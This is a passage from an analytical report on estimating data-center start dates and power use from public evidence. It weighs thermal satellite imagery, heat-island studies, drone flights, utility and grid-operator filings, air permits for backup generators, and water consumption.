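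SatVu now markets the images to investors who want to know when a data center starts up. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu says it can detect this "often" days or weeks before public announcements and provide oversight "regardless of weather". However, thick cloud blocks thermal infrared, so the satellites cannot image the ground in all weather. Each scene also covers only 16 square kilometers. SatVu's goal of up to 20 passes a day depends on a planned constellation of ten satellites, according to Payload, a space-industry news site. Hydrosat is also developing high-resolution thermal satellites, according to Faleti's *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (2026).

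### Does the surrounding land get warmer?

Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) reported in *The data heat island effect* that data centers warm the land for kilometers around. If so, free satellite data would be enough to tell when a data center started running. They used a database of more than 11,000 data centers and surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024, measured by NASA's MODIS instrument on a 500-meter grid. To reduce the influence of cities, they kept only the 8,472 data centers outside dense urban areas, and cleaning the data left 6,733 data points.

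For each site, the team compared the temperature in the month it opened with the average over earlier months, after removing seasonal effects. The average rise was 2.07 °C, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The team found a rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometers away and some effect out to 10 kilometers.

The preprint assumes that waste heat causes the warming. It does not compare the data centers with warehouses or other new buildings, which also replace vegetation with roofs and paving. Fortune (2026) reported this objection from independent researchers. In a blog post, Andy Masley calculated that exhaust heat could explain at most 3% of the warming. He attributed the rest to the buildings' hot surfaces, which raise the area's average temperature without heating the surrounding land.

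Uptime Institute's *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (2026), a note from a data center advisory organization, makes a similar criticism. Data centers power up gradually, and at 10 to 20 MW they give off relatively little heat, which leaves as a plume rather than spreading evenly. A rough calculation supports this. Land that is 1 K warmer radiates about 5 watts more per square meter, so warming all the land within 4.5 kilometers by 1 K would take about 330 MW for the extra radiation alone, or 16 to 33 times the output of a 10 to 20 MW site.

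The preprint's sudden temperature jump in the opening month is also odd, because new roofs and paving should change the temperature during construction, and servers should add heat over the months after opening. The smallest change was a rise of 0.3 °C, which is surprising because ordinary weather should have left some of the several thousand sites cooler than their earlier average. The dates or the data processing may explain part of the result.

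A later study in *Environmental Research Letters* did use control sites. According to the publisher's summary, *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026), the study followed 12 data centers near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025, through 13 years of thermal images. The ground became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler by day once a data center opened, because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, when server heat should be easiest to see, the change directly over the buildings was negligible. Warming across the wider cluster stayed below 0.3 °C.

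The study found that in drier and more continental climates, night warming began during construction, before anyone had installed servers. It also calculated that the warming in the earlier study would need 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities could release. The lead author works for the Makuhari Development Corporation, so confirmation from another group would be useful. Still, this design separates the effect of servers from that of buildings far better than the preprint does. Twelve sites in one region cannot settle what happens around a gigawatt AI campus.

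The change of roughly 2 °C from a new roof makes it hard to date when a site started operating. That change is about twice the 1 K signal in the Landsat example and can be in the opposite direction. A better baseline is an image taken after the roof and paving were complete but before the servers were turned on.

Thermometers on the ground give a clearer signal than coarse satellite images. Researchers at Arizona State University measured air temperature upwind and downwind of four 36 to 169 MW data centers in the Phoenix area. According to TechRadar's *Arizona data centers raise Phoenix temperatures by up to 4 degrees*, air at the sites was 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surrounding air. Downwind, the average rise was 0.7 to 0.9 °C and the maximum 2.2 °C. Newsbeast's *Tα data centers αυξάνουν έως και 2,7 βαθμούς τη θερμοκρασία*, a Greek report on the same study, puts the maximum at 2.7 °C and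 the reach of the effect at 100 to 500 meters.

Comparing air temperatures upwind and downwind of a site removes much of the city's background warmth, although the site's own paving also heats the air passing over it. David Sailor, the lead author, said in *Study: Data center growth could worsen Phoenix heat* that large data centers can release up to 6,000 watts of heat per square meter, mostly through rooftop cooling equipment. The extra radiation from a surface 20 K warmer than its surroundings is only 2% of that. This helps explain how a data center can noticeably warm nearby air but barely show up in satellite measurements of surface temperature.

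### Spinning fans, vapor and parked cars

Ordinary color satellite images can show fans in motion. Many satellite cameras record red, green and blue light at slightly different moments. When the colors are combined, still objects line up, but a moving object is in a different place in each color and gets colored fringes. A fan turning at 120 revolutions per minute rotates 72 degrees in a tenth of a second, so its blades can appear as patches of different colors.

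Epoch AI uses these artifacts to decide when a site has started operating. Its *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats colored artifacts on many fans, together with cars at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are running. Its *Meta Huntsville* records artifacts on only a few fans of one building and still puts the site's operating capacity at 0 MW. Fans can turn before any servers are in use, because engineers test them and wind can turn them even when their motors are off.

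Stopped fans are weak evidence that a site is idle. Cold air removes more heat, so a site may need only some of its fans in winter, and an image captures just one moment. The number of moving fans also doesn't reveal the load, because operators can save power by running many fans slowly instead of a few at full speed. A fan's power use rises roughly with the cube of its speed.

Another sign is the cloud that forms above a cooling tower when its warm, moist exhaust mixes with cold air and the invisible water vapor condenses into droplets. Suppose a tower emits saturated air at 30 °C on a day when the outside air is at 0 °C and 70% humidity. An equal mixture of the two is at 15 °C and has a vapor pressure of about 23 hectopascals. Air at that temperature can hold only 17, so the excess forms a visible cloud. On a 35 °C day with 20% humidity, the mixture has a vapor pressure of about 27 hectopascals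 and can hold 49, so no cloud appears even though the tower may be working just as hard.

Visible vapor is good evidence that a cooling tower is shedding heat, and Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* treats it as clear evidence that two buildings were running. In warm or dry weather, a lack of vapor is only weak evidence that a site is idle, and at a dry-cooled site it is no evidence at all. The size of the vapor cloud is a poor measure of load because it varies with temperature, humidity and wind.

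Parked cars are the weakest of these signs. They show that people are on site, but those people may be electricians or server installers, and a finished data center needs few staff. Cars are more useful alongside other evidence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines them with fan artifacts and the state of construction.

### Drones and aircraft

A drone flies close enough to show individual fans, pipes and transformers in a thermal image. It can work below the clouds and before dawn, and film long enough to show whether fans keep turning. It might also spot warm air outlets on the sides of buildings that a satellite would miss, which could help with the standard Amazon buildings that have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI uses drone video and thermal images to judge when some sites are operating.

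SynMax, a company that sells data on energy and construction, flew a thermal drone over Fairwater on August 20, 2026. Only parts of the cooling array for one data hall were warm, and the company concluded that the hall was running at partial load or still ramping up. The uneven heat fits that explanation, but the operator may also have switched off some cooling units because the others were sufficient.

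Drone flights have also contradicted published start dates. An industry database gave July 31, 2026 as the start date for Core Scientific's 100 MW hall in Muskogee, Oklahoma, but SynMax reported that its drone found the hall already running on July 15. SynMax's satellite monitoring had suggested as early as May that the hall was probably active, but could not confirm it.

A 50 MW unit at the Vineland data center had a reported start date of October 2025. SynMax found that the cooling units covering its roof were uniformly cold and concluded that the unit was not yet on.

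A lack of heat is more conclusive than its presence. If all of a unit's cooling equipment is cold, the unit cannot be running at full load. Warm equipment shows only that some heat is leaving, which may happen well before normal operation. SynMax, which monitors OpenAI's Stargate construction, says it expects commissioning to appear as intermittent or partial heat.

These findings come from a company that sells the flights, and checking them against operators' records would be a stronger test. Other groups could afford to repeat the work, however, because SynMax charges $1,000 for a dedicated visit, including the raw footage and an analysis.

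A drone needs an operator nearby and permission to use the airspace, so drones work best in open countries and at known sites. Crewed aircraft can cover more ground per trip and still take much sharper thermal images than a satellite. As flights over xAI's turbines in Memphis showed, they are especially useful for gas turbines, whose exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than a chiller's.

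## Utility filings, power contracts and grid measurements

A utility meters the power its customers use, but outsiders rarely see the readings for a single site. However, a large data center often needs new lines, substations and power plants, and the utility may have to ask a regulator for permission to build them. The utility's filings can show the site's approximate size years before cooling units are installed and outsiders can count them.

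### From inquiry to energization

A developer usually starts by asking a utility how much power it could supply at a location, and by when. If the answer is promising, the developer files an interconnection request, which is an application to connect to the grid. Engineers then study whether the lines and substations can carry the extra load. The developer and the utility sign a service agreement, which may include a ramp schedule showing how demand will rise as buildings open. If the utility needs new plants or lines, it may have to justify them to its regulator, whose file on the case is called a docket. Finally, the utility turns on the supply, a step called energization.

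| Stage | What it can show | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Rough size, area and date, but almost always private | Weak, because asking costs little |
| Interconnection request | Megawatts, connection point and requested date, though often public only as regional totals | Weak without a large deposit |
| Grid study | Megawatts the grid can supply, and the lines and substations this would take | Moderate, because the customer may still not build |
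| Service agreement | Contracted megawatts, ramp schedule and minimum payments, often confidential | Strong once signed, though the parties can renegotiate |
| Regulator's docket | Plants, lines, sites, costs and target dates, often without the customer's name or megawatts | Strong on the utility's plans, weaker on the customer's |
| Energization | Approved load and measured demand, rarely public for one site | Strongest |

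The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, separates loads that have permission to energize from loads it has observed operating. For operating loads, ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) adds together each load's highest consumption to date, even if the peaks came at different times. Measured peaks are better evidence of size than connection ratings because data centers use only around half of the capacity they request.

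### Why queues overstate demand

In June 2026 ERCOT was tracking about 474 GW of requests from large loads, around 90% of it for data centers, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by its chief executive. That is five and a half times the Texas grid's record demand, which ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* reports as 85,508 MW in August 2023. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* puts the queue at 63 GW at the end of 2024.

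Much of this demand will never appear. A company that wants one 500 MW site may file requests in several places and build where it can get power soonest. Developers with land but no tenant also file, because a place in the queue makes the land easier to sell, and several of them may be hoping for the same tenant. ABC13 reports that large-load projects accounted for more than 250,000 MW of the 367,790 MW peak in ERCOT's preliminary forecast for 2032, so official forecasts are not necessarily an independent check.

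ERCOT has started to filter the requests by studying them in batches. By late July, about 205 GW had qualified for the first study, called Batch Zero. Another 315 projects, totaling roughly 274 GW, lacked a qualifying earlier grid study. Some of those projects may be serious but new. ERCOT also dropped 47 projects that had not supplied a computer model of how their equipment would respond to grid disturbances.

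Applicants must post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500 MW site. This should discourage idle requests, but it is less than 0.2% of the site's cost, which is roughly $15 billion at Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. ERCOT will therefore also check whether a sample of applicants have equipment orders, land agreements and contracts with users. The study will give each project a yearly allocation of megawatts from 2028 to 2032, which is a much better guide to timing than the date the developer requested.

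Only a small amount of the requested load is running so far. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an independent compilation of ERCOT's slides, lists 9,042 MW as approved to energize in March 2026 and 3,883 MW as observed operating. The site divides the operating load by the May queue of about 439 GW and gets 0.9%. Most of the requests are recent, so this is not a completion rate. *Large Load Update* (Henry, 2026), from the body that oversees reliability in Texas, says most projects were aiming to start by the second quarter of 2028. A fairer comparison is with the September 2022 queue of 38.1 GW. The load operating three and a half years later was about 10% of that, though some of it may come from projects that applied earlier or later.

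The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), whose grid covers parts of 15 states from Minnesota to Louisiana, runs a fast-track queue for new power plants. Applicants must identify the new load or shortage that their plant will address, and a state regulator or similar authority must confirm the need. MISO had received 47 applications for more than 26.5 GW of generation by late August 2025, according to S&P Global (2025). These applications are firmer evidence than most Texas load requests because someone besides the developer has confirmed the need. The largest of the first ten that MISO accepted was for a gas plant in Richland Parish, Louisiana, to supply a data center for Meta.

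### Entergy's first filing for Meta

In October 2024 Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest utility, asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve three gas plants for an unnamed customer, later identified as Laidley LLC, a subsidiary of Meta. Before the name came out, a reporter worked out much of the plan from hundreds of pages of redacted filings. Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* placed the data center at or beside Franklin Farms, a 1,400-acre state-owned site near Holly Ridge. Entergy planned 1,500 MW of gas generation there and a 754 MW plant in the south of the state, and wanted a decision within ten months.

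The public versions of the filings left out the data center's power demand but gave the capacities of the three power plants, which totaled 2,262 MW. *Direct Testimony of Devi Glick* (April 2025), written for the Sierra Club, disclosed that Meta had raised its load forecast, which now exceeded the plants' combined capacity. Both forecasts were blacked out, but a reader could conclude that the site would need more than about 2.26 GW. MISO's fast-track documents later supported this, listing the need as "greater than 2.00-2.25 GW".

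At a peak PUE of 1.2, a facility drawing 2,262 MW would have about 1,885 MW for IT equipment. With chips as efficient as Abilene's, that could power about 2.3 million H100 equivalents, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene.

The investment figures were a much worse guide. The 2024 filings mentioned at least $5 billion, which buys only about 130 MW of IT power at Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt. Entergy Louisiana (2025) raised the figure to at least $10 billion in a motion asking the commission to approve a settlement, but that would still buy only 260 MW. These minimums may exclude the servers, which make up most of the cost.

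Dates were easier to find. Glick testified that Meta planned to start taking power for construction in 2025 and reach full load by 2029. Kunkel (2025), a witness for two groups opposing the application, gives due dates of December 2028 for the two plants beside the site and December 2029 for the third. Servers could start earlier because Entergy could supply them from existing plants. The sources differ slightly on the Richland Parish generation, which MISO listed as 1,640 MW due in August 2028 and the state filing listed as 1,508 MW due that December.

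The contract offered some assurance that the load was real, since it ran for 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions, and included minimum monthly charges meant to cover the cost of the plants. But Kunkel pointed out that the version before the commission was not final, because Meta had decided to increase its load and this had reopened the negotiations. According to Glick, neither company had supplied hourly demand, so the docket contained no evidence of how the site would operate.

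The commission approved the plants in August 2025, and Entergy's quarterly reports have since shown some of the progress. WWNO's *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (2026) describes the November report. The contractor for the southern plant was preparing the ground, and Entergy had acquired 41 of the 320 tracts it needed for a transmission line. The plant's estimated cost had risen by 63%, to $1.755 billion. According to an earlier report, Entergy told Meta of the increase in January, and Meta told Entergy in February to keep building. A customer's decision to continue at a higher price is better evidence of commitment than its original forecast.

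### The second filing

Entergy asked for seven more gas plants on March 25, 2026. *Filing notice* (2026), its legal notice in a local newspaper, mentioned only "a new customer" in northeast Louisiana, although Entergy named Meta in a press release about the deal. Burgess (2026), another witness for the opponents, lists the plants and their target dates, citing tables that Entergy had marked as highly sensitive. Combined with the dates for the first three plants, these dates give a rough timetable for the site's growth.

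| Target date | Plants | Total gas capacity |
|---|---|---|
| December 2028 | Two at Franklin Farms | 1,508 MW |
| December 2029 | Waterford 5 | 2,262 MW |
| March 2030 | Richland 1 and 2 | 3,770 MW |
| October 2030 | Richland 3 and 4 | 5,278 MW |
| December 2030 | Pointe Coupee 1 and 2 | 6,786 MW |
| June 2031 | Pointe Coupee 3 | 7,540 MW |

Burgess's public testimony also says the new load will reach its full contracted level in September 2031, three months after the last plant is due. It omits the number of megawatts and the dates when construction and testing power begin. He considers the schedule risky because so many plants would be under construction at once.

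The total of 7.54 GW probably overstates the data center's demand, because utilities also need spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. In Entergy's press release, Meta said the site could grow to 5 GW, but not whether this meant IT power or facility power. If it meant IT power, the whole facility would need about 6 GW. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the plants, says in The Lens' *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (2026) that the expansion would more than double the site's demand. The first phase needed more than 2.26 GW, so this implies at least 4.5 GW. A careful outsider would therefore estimate the demand at about 4.5 to 7.5 GW.

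Opponents have tried to get the actual figure for Meta's electricity demand. An administrative law judge ruled in the summer of 2026 that Meta had to hand over evidence of it, but the commission overturned the ruling three to one (McEwen, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*, 2026). The opponents appealed in September. They have since asked a court to stop the commission from voting on the seven plants on December 16 (Hawkins, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*, 2026).

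### Looking for one site in regional demand

Grid operators publish hourly demand, usually for the whole grid and a few large zones, but not for individual customers. A 500 MW data center would be only 0.6% of record demand in Texas. It would be more noticeable on a mild night, when most other customers use less, but weather can still change total demand by far more than 500 MW.

An analyst can remove much of this variation with a model that predicts demand from temperature and the day of the week. The model's remaining error determines how small a change it can detect. If the typical daily error is σ, and the analyst compares n days before the site starts with n days after, the standard error of the difference is

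σ × √(2/n)

Suppose σ is 1,000 MW for a large grid. For a 500 MW step to be three times the standard error, the analyst needs 72 days of data on each side of the step, or almost five months in all. In a small zone where σ is 100 MW, one day on each side would be enough. These figures assume that each day's error is independent of the others. In practice, a heat wave can skew the model's estimates for a week, so the analyst would need more days.

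Data centers also tend to start in stages. Each Abilene building needs about 147 MW, and detecting a step of that size on the large grid would take more than two years of data both before and after it. Other customers would join and leave the grid in that time, and the next building would open long before the analysis was finished. Hourly data are therefore most useful for a very large site in a small zone, when other evidence already gives an approximate start date. Second-by-second measurements could reveal more, but operators do not normally publish them.

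### Distorted power in nearby homes

Household sensors can pick up another possible sign of a data center. In the United States the grid's voltage should rise and fall smoothly 60 times a second. Computer power supplies and other electronics can draw current unevenly, which adds smaller waves at multiples of that frequency, called harmonics. Engineers measure their combined strength as total harmonic distortion:

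THD = √(V₂² + V₃² + V₄² + …) / V₁

V₁ is the voltage of the main 60-hertz wave, V₂ is the voltage of the wave at twice that frequency, and so on. If the only harmonics are the fifth, at 4% of the main wave, and the seventh, at 3%, the total distortion is 5%.

Bloomberg compared power distortion readings from Whisker Labs, which sells sensors that detect electrical fire hazards in homes, with the locations of large data centers. According to heise online's *AI energy hunger*, the analysis used about 770,000 sensors and covered February to October 2024. More than half of the homes with the worst distortion were within 20 miles of major data centers. Data Center Dynamics' *AI data centers causing distortions in US power grid* reports that more than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings came from within 50 miles.

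These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the homes in the data were equally close to a data center. Many data centers are near cities, where most people live, so a large share of any set of household readings would come from within 50 miles of one. Factories, solar panels and car chargers can also distort the voltage.

Dominion Energy and ComEd, utilities that serve many data centers in Virginia and Illinois, disputed the findings. They said home sensors do not accurately measure harmonics on the wider grid, according to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. That newsletter publishes chatbot-written summaries, so it is a weak source for the utilities' exact position. The objection is plausible because a home sensor is behind a local transformer, and equipment on the same street may affect its readings more than a data center miles away.

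The sensors are also poor at locating a site, since a circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 1,250 square miles. They might be better at showing when a known site started operating. If distortion rose at many homes served by the same substation just after a data center opened, but not at similar homes elsewhere, the data center would be a likely cause. The size of the change still would not show how much power the site uses, because operators can install filters that remove harmonics.

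### When the power never reaches the grid

Behind-the-meter generation weakens all of this evidence, because the grid supplies only what the site does not make for itself:

grid draw = facility power − on-site power used

A 1,000 MW facility that gets 800 MW from its own turbines looks like a 200 MW customer in grid data. If it generates all its own power, it does not appear in grid demand and may never need a service agreement. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, says it discovered Amazon's plan for a 7.65 GW gas plant to supply a data center campus in West Texas, and that Amazon later confirmed the report. If the plant ran at full power without a grid connection, ERCOT's demand figures would exclude a load equal to 9% of the Texas demand record.

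Some campuses use both grid and off-grid power. Cleanview reports that Meta has added tents powered by off-grid gas turbines to its Prometheus campus in Ohio, which also has older data center buildings. An estimate based only on the campus's grid connection would leave out the tents. By contrast, Entergy owns the plants beside the Richland Parish site, and they will feed the wider grid.

Grid data can also be misleading when an existing power plant starts sending its output directly to a data center next to it, because the grid operator may see a loss of supply instead of a rise in demand. ERCOT now restricts some of these arrangements so that it can still call on the plants in an emergency.

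On-site power can also make a site seem to start later than it did. Epoch AI expects almost every large data center to connect to the grid eventually, even if it uses its own turbines to open sooner. When it connects, grid demand may jump even though the servers have been running for months. To estimate the site's full size, an analyst has to add the on-site generation to the grid supply. Air permits may list the turbines' capacity, but the total will be too high if some of them are spares.

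## Air, zoning and building permits

In the United States, a gas plant that bypasses the utility's meter normally still needs an air permit because it burns fuel. Analysts used air and construction permits to help connect Amazon with its planned gas plant in West Texas, according to Gulf News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*. Data centers that rely on the grid usually need air permits too, for their backup generators.

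### What an air permit lists

Engines are usually the reason a data center needs an air permit, according to ALL4's *Data Center Webinar* (2026), a consultant's guide to the rules in Virginia. Most are diesel backup generators, whose exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and fine particles. Some sites also have gas turbines or gas engines, which may run all year.

States issue most air permits under the federal Clean Air Act. For operating permits, a "major source" is generally one that could emit 100 tons a year of a common pollutant, though the threshold is lower where the air is already poor. The calculation covers the whole campus. Minor sources face fewer requirements, and a large site can qualify as minor by accepting limits on its emissions. Amanda Garcia, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, says in Marketplace's *Proposed EPA rollbacks could nix public comment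 requirements for data centers* (2026) that many data centers do this.

A permit application typically gives the number of engines, their model and rating, and the hours they may run. Epoch AI finds that the documents often include blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. One permit from Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality covers 92 Cummins QSK60-G26 diesel generators, each with a 3,626-horsepower engine and an electrical output of 2,500 kilowatts. If a permit gives only horsepower, an analyst can multiply it by 0.746 to convert it to kilowatts, then subtract several percent for losses in the generator (about 8% for these Cummins units).

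Outsiders can learn little about the servers from the permitted generator hours. Data centers in Oregon need to run their generators for only about 12 hours a year for maintenance, according to OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026). A higher limit may be the most hours an emissions cap allows. Trinity Consultants, an environmental consulting firm, gives Virginia's basic standard for emergency diesel engines as 6 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour. At that rate, the 92 engines would emit about 2.2 tons an hour and reach 100 tons in 45 hours.

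### From generators to megawatts

Full backup has to carry the cooling as well as the servers, so generator capacity corresponds to facility power. Operators also install spares in case an engine fails to start. For G generators of rating R, with spare capacity equal to a fraction s of the load,

facility power = G × R / (1 + s)

Dividing by the peak PUE then gives the IT power.

Suppose a permit lists 60 generators of 3 MW each, or 180 MW in total. With 20% spare capacity, they could support a 150 MW facility. At a peak PUE of 1.3, that leaves about 115 MW for IT equipment.

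A spare capacity of 20% would fit groups of six generators in which five carry the load and one is spare. Engineers call one spare per group "n+1". Trinity Consultants reports that most data centers use n+1 or n+2, but a permit may not show how large the groups are. Virginia's regulator has said it generally expects the spares to be emergency-only units, and the other generators to have cleaner exhaust and permission to run outside emergencies. A permit that follows this pattern would show how many generators are spares.

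| What the 60 generators cover | Facility power | IT power at a peak PUE of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole load, with one spare for every five needed | 150 MW | 115 MW |
| Whole load, with two spares for the entire site | 174 MW | 134 MW |
| Whole load, with twice as many generators as needed | 90 MW | 69 MW |
| Half the load, with 20% spare | 300 MW | 231 MW |
| A quarter of the load, with 20% spare | 600 MW | 462 MW |

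Partial backup causes the largest errors. Epoch AI says operators often size backup for a site's peak load but sometimes install much less, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that a training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so a developer may prefer to spend the money on chips.

Estimates of IT power based on permitted diesel generators can be far off, as at the Abilene site. In 2024 its developers obtained permits for 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators, according to the Texas Tribune. If each diesel generator is rated at 3 MW, they total 186 MW and could support 155 MW with 20% spare, barely enough for one of the eight buildings. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that leaves 111 MW of IT power, less than a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate of 824 MW.

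The turbines explain part of the gap, since Crusoe says they are only for backup. The permits allow more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. A simple gas turbine emits about 0.5 to 0.6 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so that limit corresponds to turbines totaling roughly 300 to 365 MW running all year. The diesel generators bring the backup to about 460 to 520 MW, less than half of the planned 1.2 GW. The 2024 permits may also have covered only the first buildings.

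### Virginia's public list

Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* listed 195 permits on September 8, 2026, with each site's name, registration number, date of issue and location. More than 50 were in Amazon's name. Virginia DEQ's *Air Permits* links to a spreadsheet of all active applications, where a site can appear before it has a permit. The applications are worth checking because approval can come quickly once an application is complete. The department judged an application from Vantage Data Centers for diesel generators and gas turbines complete on September 12, 2023, and issued the permit three days later (Virginia DEQ, 2023).

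The number of permits differs from the number of data centers. Visa has four permits under one registration number, while a single permit covers seven Amazon facilities. The list also includes banks, a hospital group and a permit from 2000, and doesn't show which sites have AI chips. It gives no megawatt figures, so an analyst needs the permits themselves and may have to request them under the state's freedom of information law.

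The state's permit list can still help identify an owner. The equipment list for the 92 Cummins generators gives an original permit date of December 27, 2023. Only one permit on the state's list has that date, and it belongs to four Amazon facilities in Loudoun County. The match isn't certain, because the department may have replaced the original permit with a newer one. If it is right, the generators' 230 MW would support about 192 MW of facility power with 20% spare. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that is 160 MW of IT power, or 40 MW per facility. Generator permits are especially useful for Amazon's standard buildings without visible fans, and these facilities may be of that type.

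Researchers use such records to find sites across the country. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* cites Virginia's list as a source. Cleanview now counts more than 1,300 operating data centers in the United States and 2,231 planned or in development, according to CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says*. It classes only about 100 of the operating sites as hyperscale (at least 100 MW at peak). That is far fewer than the 403 in the study by Guidi and colleagues, so the two counts evidently use different definitions.

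### Zoning cases, building permits and tax agreements

If zoning rules do not already allow a data center on a site, the developer usually has to submit a site plan and attend a public hearing. The National League of Cities' *Key Questions for Considering a Data Center in Your Community* (2026) suggests that officials ask about backup power and whether the site will need new power plants or transmission lines. Answers given at a hearing may enter the public record long before an air permit does.

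A zoning application is weak evidence that anyone will build. The planning commission in Wilmington, Ohio, put off a decision on a proposed Amazon data center because of "unanswered questions", GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports. Proposals for federal land appear in separate federal records, which list 35 related to data centers, 17 of them for campuses, according to DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*.

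Building permits usually come later and cover particular structures. They often give the floor area, the contractor and the declared construction cost, which usually leaves out the servers. Electrical and cooling work may have separate permits. A final inspection or certificate of occupancy can show when a building was ready for use, although the servers may not have been running yet.

In a tax-abatement agreement, a local government reduces a company's taxes in return for investment. The agreement normally identifies the property and the company, and may set a minimum investment and a deadline. Epoch AI cites one for Crusoe's Goodnight data center in Texas as an example of a useful document.

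Tax and bond records can also identify a tenant. In January 2024, a development authority in Fulton County, Georgia, approved a $700 million investment by X Corp, owner of the social network X, in AI training hardware for an Atlanta data center. Globaïa's *Datacenter Buildout*, a third-party data file, cites the authority's fact sheet and places the resulting xAI cluster in a building run by QTS. An air permit for the building might have named only QTS. Epoch AI's cost model puts servers and networks at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so $700 million would equip about 27 MW, enough for roughly 18,000 H100s at 1.48 kilowatts each.

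### Gaps in the record

Epoch AI considers permits among the most reliable sources about future plans, but plans change. Meta started Prometheus as a conventional data center in 2017 and turned it toward AI in early 2025. GlobeSt reports that the site's power was due to rise from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. Permits for the original buildings would not have shown this change. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI's estimate for the site uses land-use maps, turbine permits and images of cooling equipment.

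An application may cover only part of a site. Virginia now expects stronger pollution controls on data center diesel generators if the application arrived on or after July 1, 2026. Oil & Gas Watch's *Data Centers Raced to Beat Virginia’s New Clean Air Law* describes a developer that applied the day before for 21 generators at one of four planned buildings. Anyone who mistook that application for the whole campus could underestimate its size by a factor of four. Other developers applied before the deadline too, including AVAIO, which requested permits for 280 generators in Appomattox. Application dates from the months before the deadline may therefore be a poor guide to when construction will begin.

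Some equipment runs without a permit, so an estimate based only on permit files would miss it. At the DataOne site in Vineland, New Jersey, reporters found more than 60 unpermitted gas generators, according to Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'*. The reporters' thermal drone footage showed 45 running at once, Common Dreams reports. The same problem arose with xAI's turbines in Memphis.

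Permit records also vary from place to place. Virginia has a public list, but some local governments put nothing online. In Texas, developers can use "permits by rule" and "standard permits", which are simplified approvals with little public notice. At least 38 Texas data centers have received minor permits since 2024, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*. Permit records differ even more between countries, so a method that works in Virginia may not work abroad.

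Outsiders can, however, use differences in the rules to help decide where to search. Projects need more rigorous permits in areas that fail federal air-quality standards, so developers often build just outside those areas. Better Data Center Project's *Where is “Bring Your Own Power” being built?* (2026) found four gas projects within a few miles of the Dallas–Fort Worth area's ozone boundary.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

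In September 2025 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidance that lets developers build foundations, steel frames and outer walls before they receive an air permit, according to Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*. They still cannot install the engines or the engines' foundations. EPA (2026) proposed a rule in May to write similar permission into its regulations, and National Law Review's *What’s New in New Source Review?* still described it as a proposal that autumn. Satellite images may therefore show a large shell that was built legally but has no air permit yet.

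A second proposal would make permits harder to notice. On July 7, 2026, EPA proposed to end the federal requirement for public notice and a 30-day comment period before states issue certain minor-source permits. The agency received more than 4,200 comments (Jones, 2026, *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback*). EPA says the change would let states choose their own process and would not weaken emission standards. A final rule is likely in 2027, according to Boston 25 News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark on data center*.

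The effect would vary by state, since states could keep their notices. A permit issued without notice might still be available on request, but an outsider would need to know it existed. Little would change in some places. The environmental group Sierra Club's survey *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs* says Virginia already permits data center generators with almost no public notice. Virginia's online list partly makes up for this.

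A federal rule published in January 2026 reduces permit obligations for some "temporary" turbines, according to Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026). Sites that use such turbines for on-site power before they connect to the grid may therefore leave fewer permit documents from their early months.

In July 2026, EPA (2026) announced guidance that the Acid Rain Program does not apply to power plants with no connection to a public grid. Plants in that program generally report their hourly output and emissions, which EPA publishes. For an off-grid plant that supplies a single data center, those reports would have shown roughly how much power the site used each hour, while an air permit shows only what the plant is allowed to run.

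## Water records and cooling load

A water meter, unlike an air permit, records what a site actually used. If the site cools by evaporation, an analyst can use the amount of water to estimate how much heat the site gave off, and from that how much power it drew.

### From water to heat

Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.45 megajoules (MJ) at ordinary outdoor temperatures. One megawatt is 86,400 MJ a day, so shedding 1 MW entirely by evaporation takes

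86,400 / 2.45 ≈ 35,300 kg of water a day

or about 35 cubic meters. A 100 MW site would evaporate about 3,500 cubic meters a day, which is 0.93 million US gallons.

The site has to take in more water than this. Minerals stay behind when water evaporates and would eventually coat the equipment, so operators drain some of the tower water and replace it. The cycles of concentration, C, is the mineral concentration in the tower water divided by that in the fresh supply. In steady operation the drained water carries away minerals as fast as the supply brings them in, so the supply must be C times the volume drained. The supply must also equal the evaporation plus the volume drained, which gives

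make-up = evaporation × C / (C − 1)

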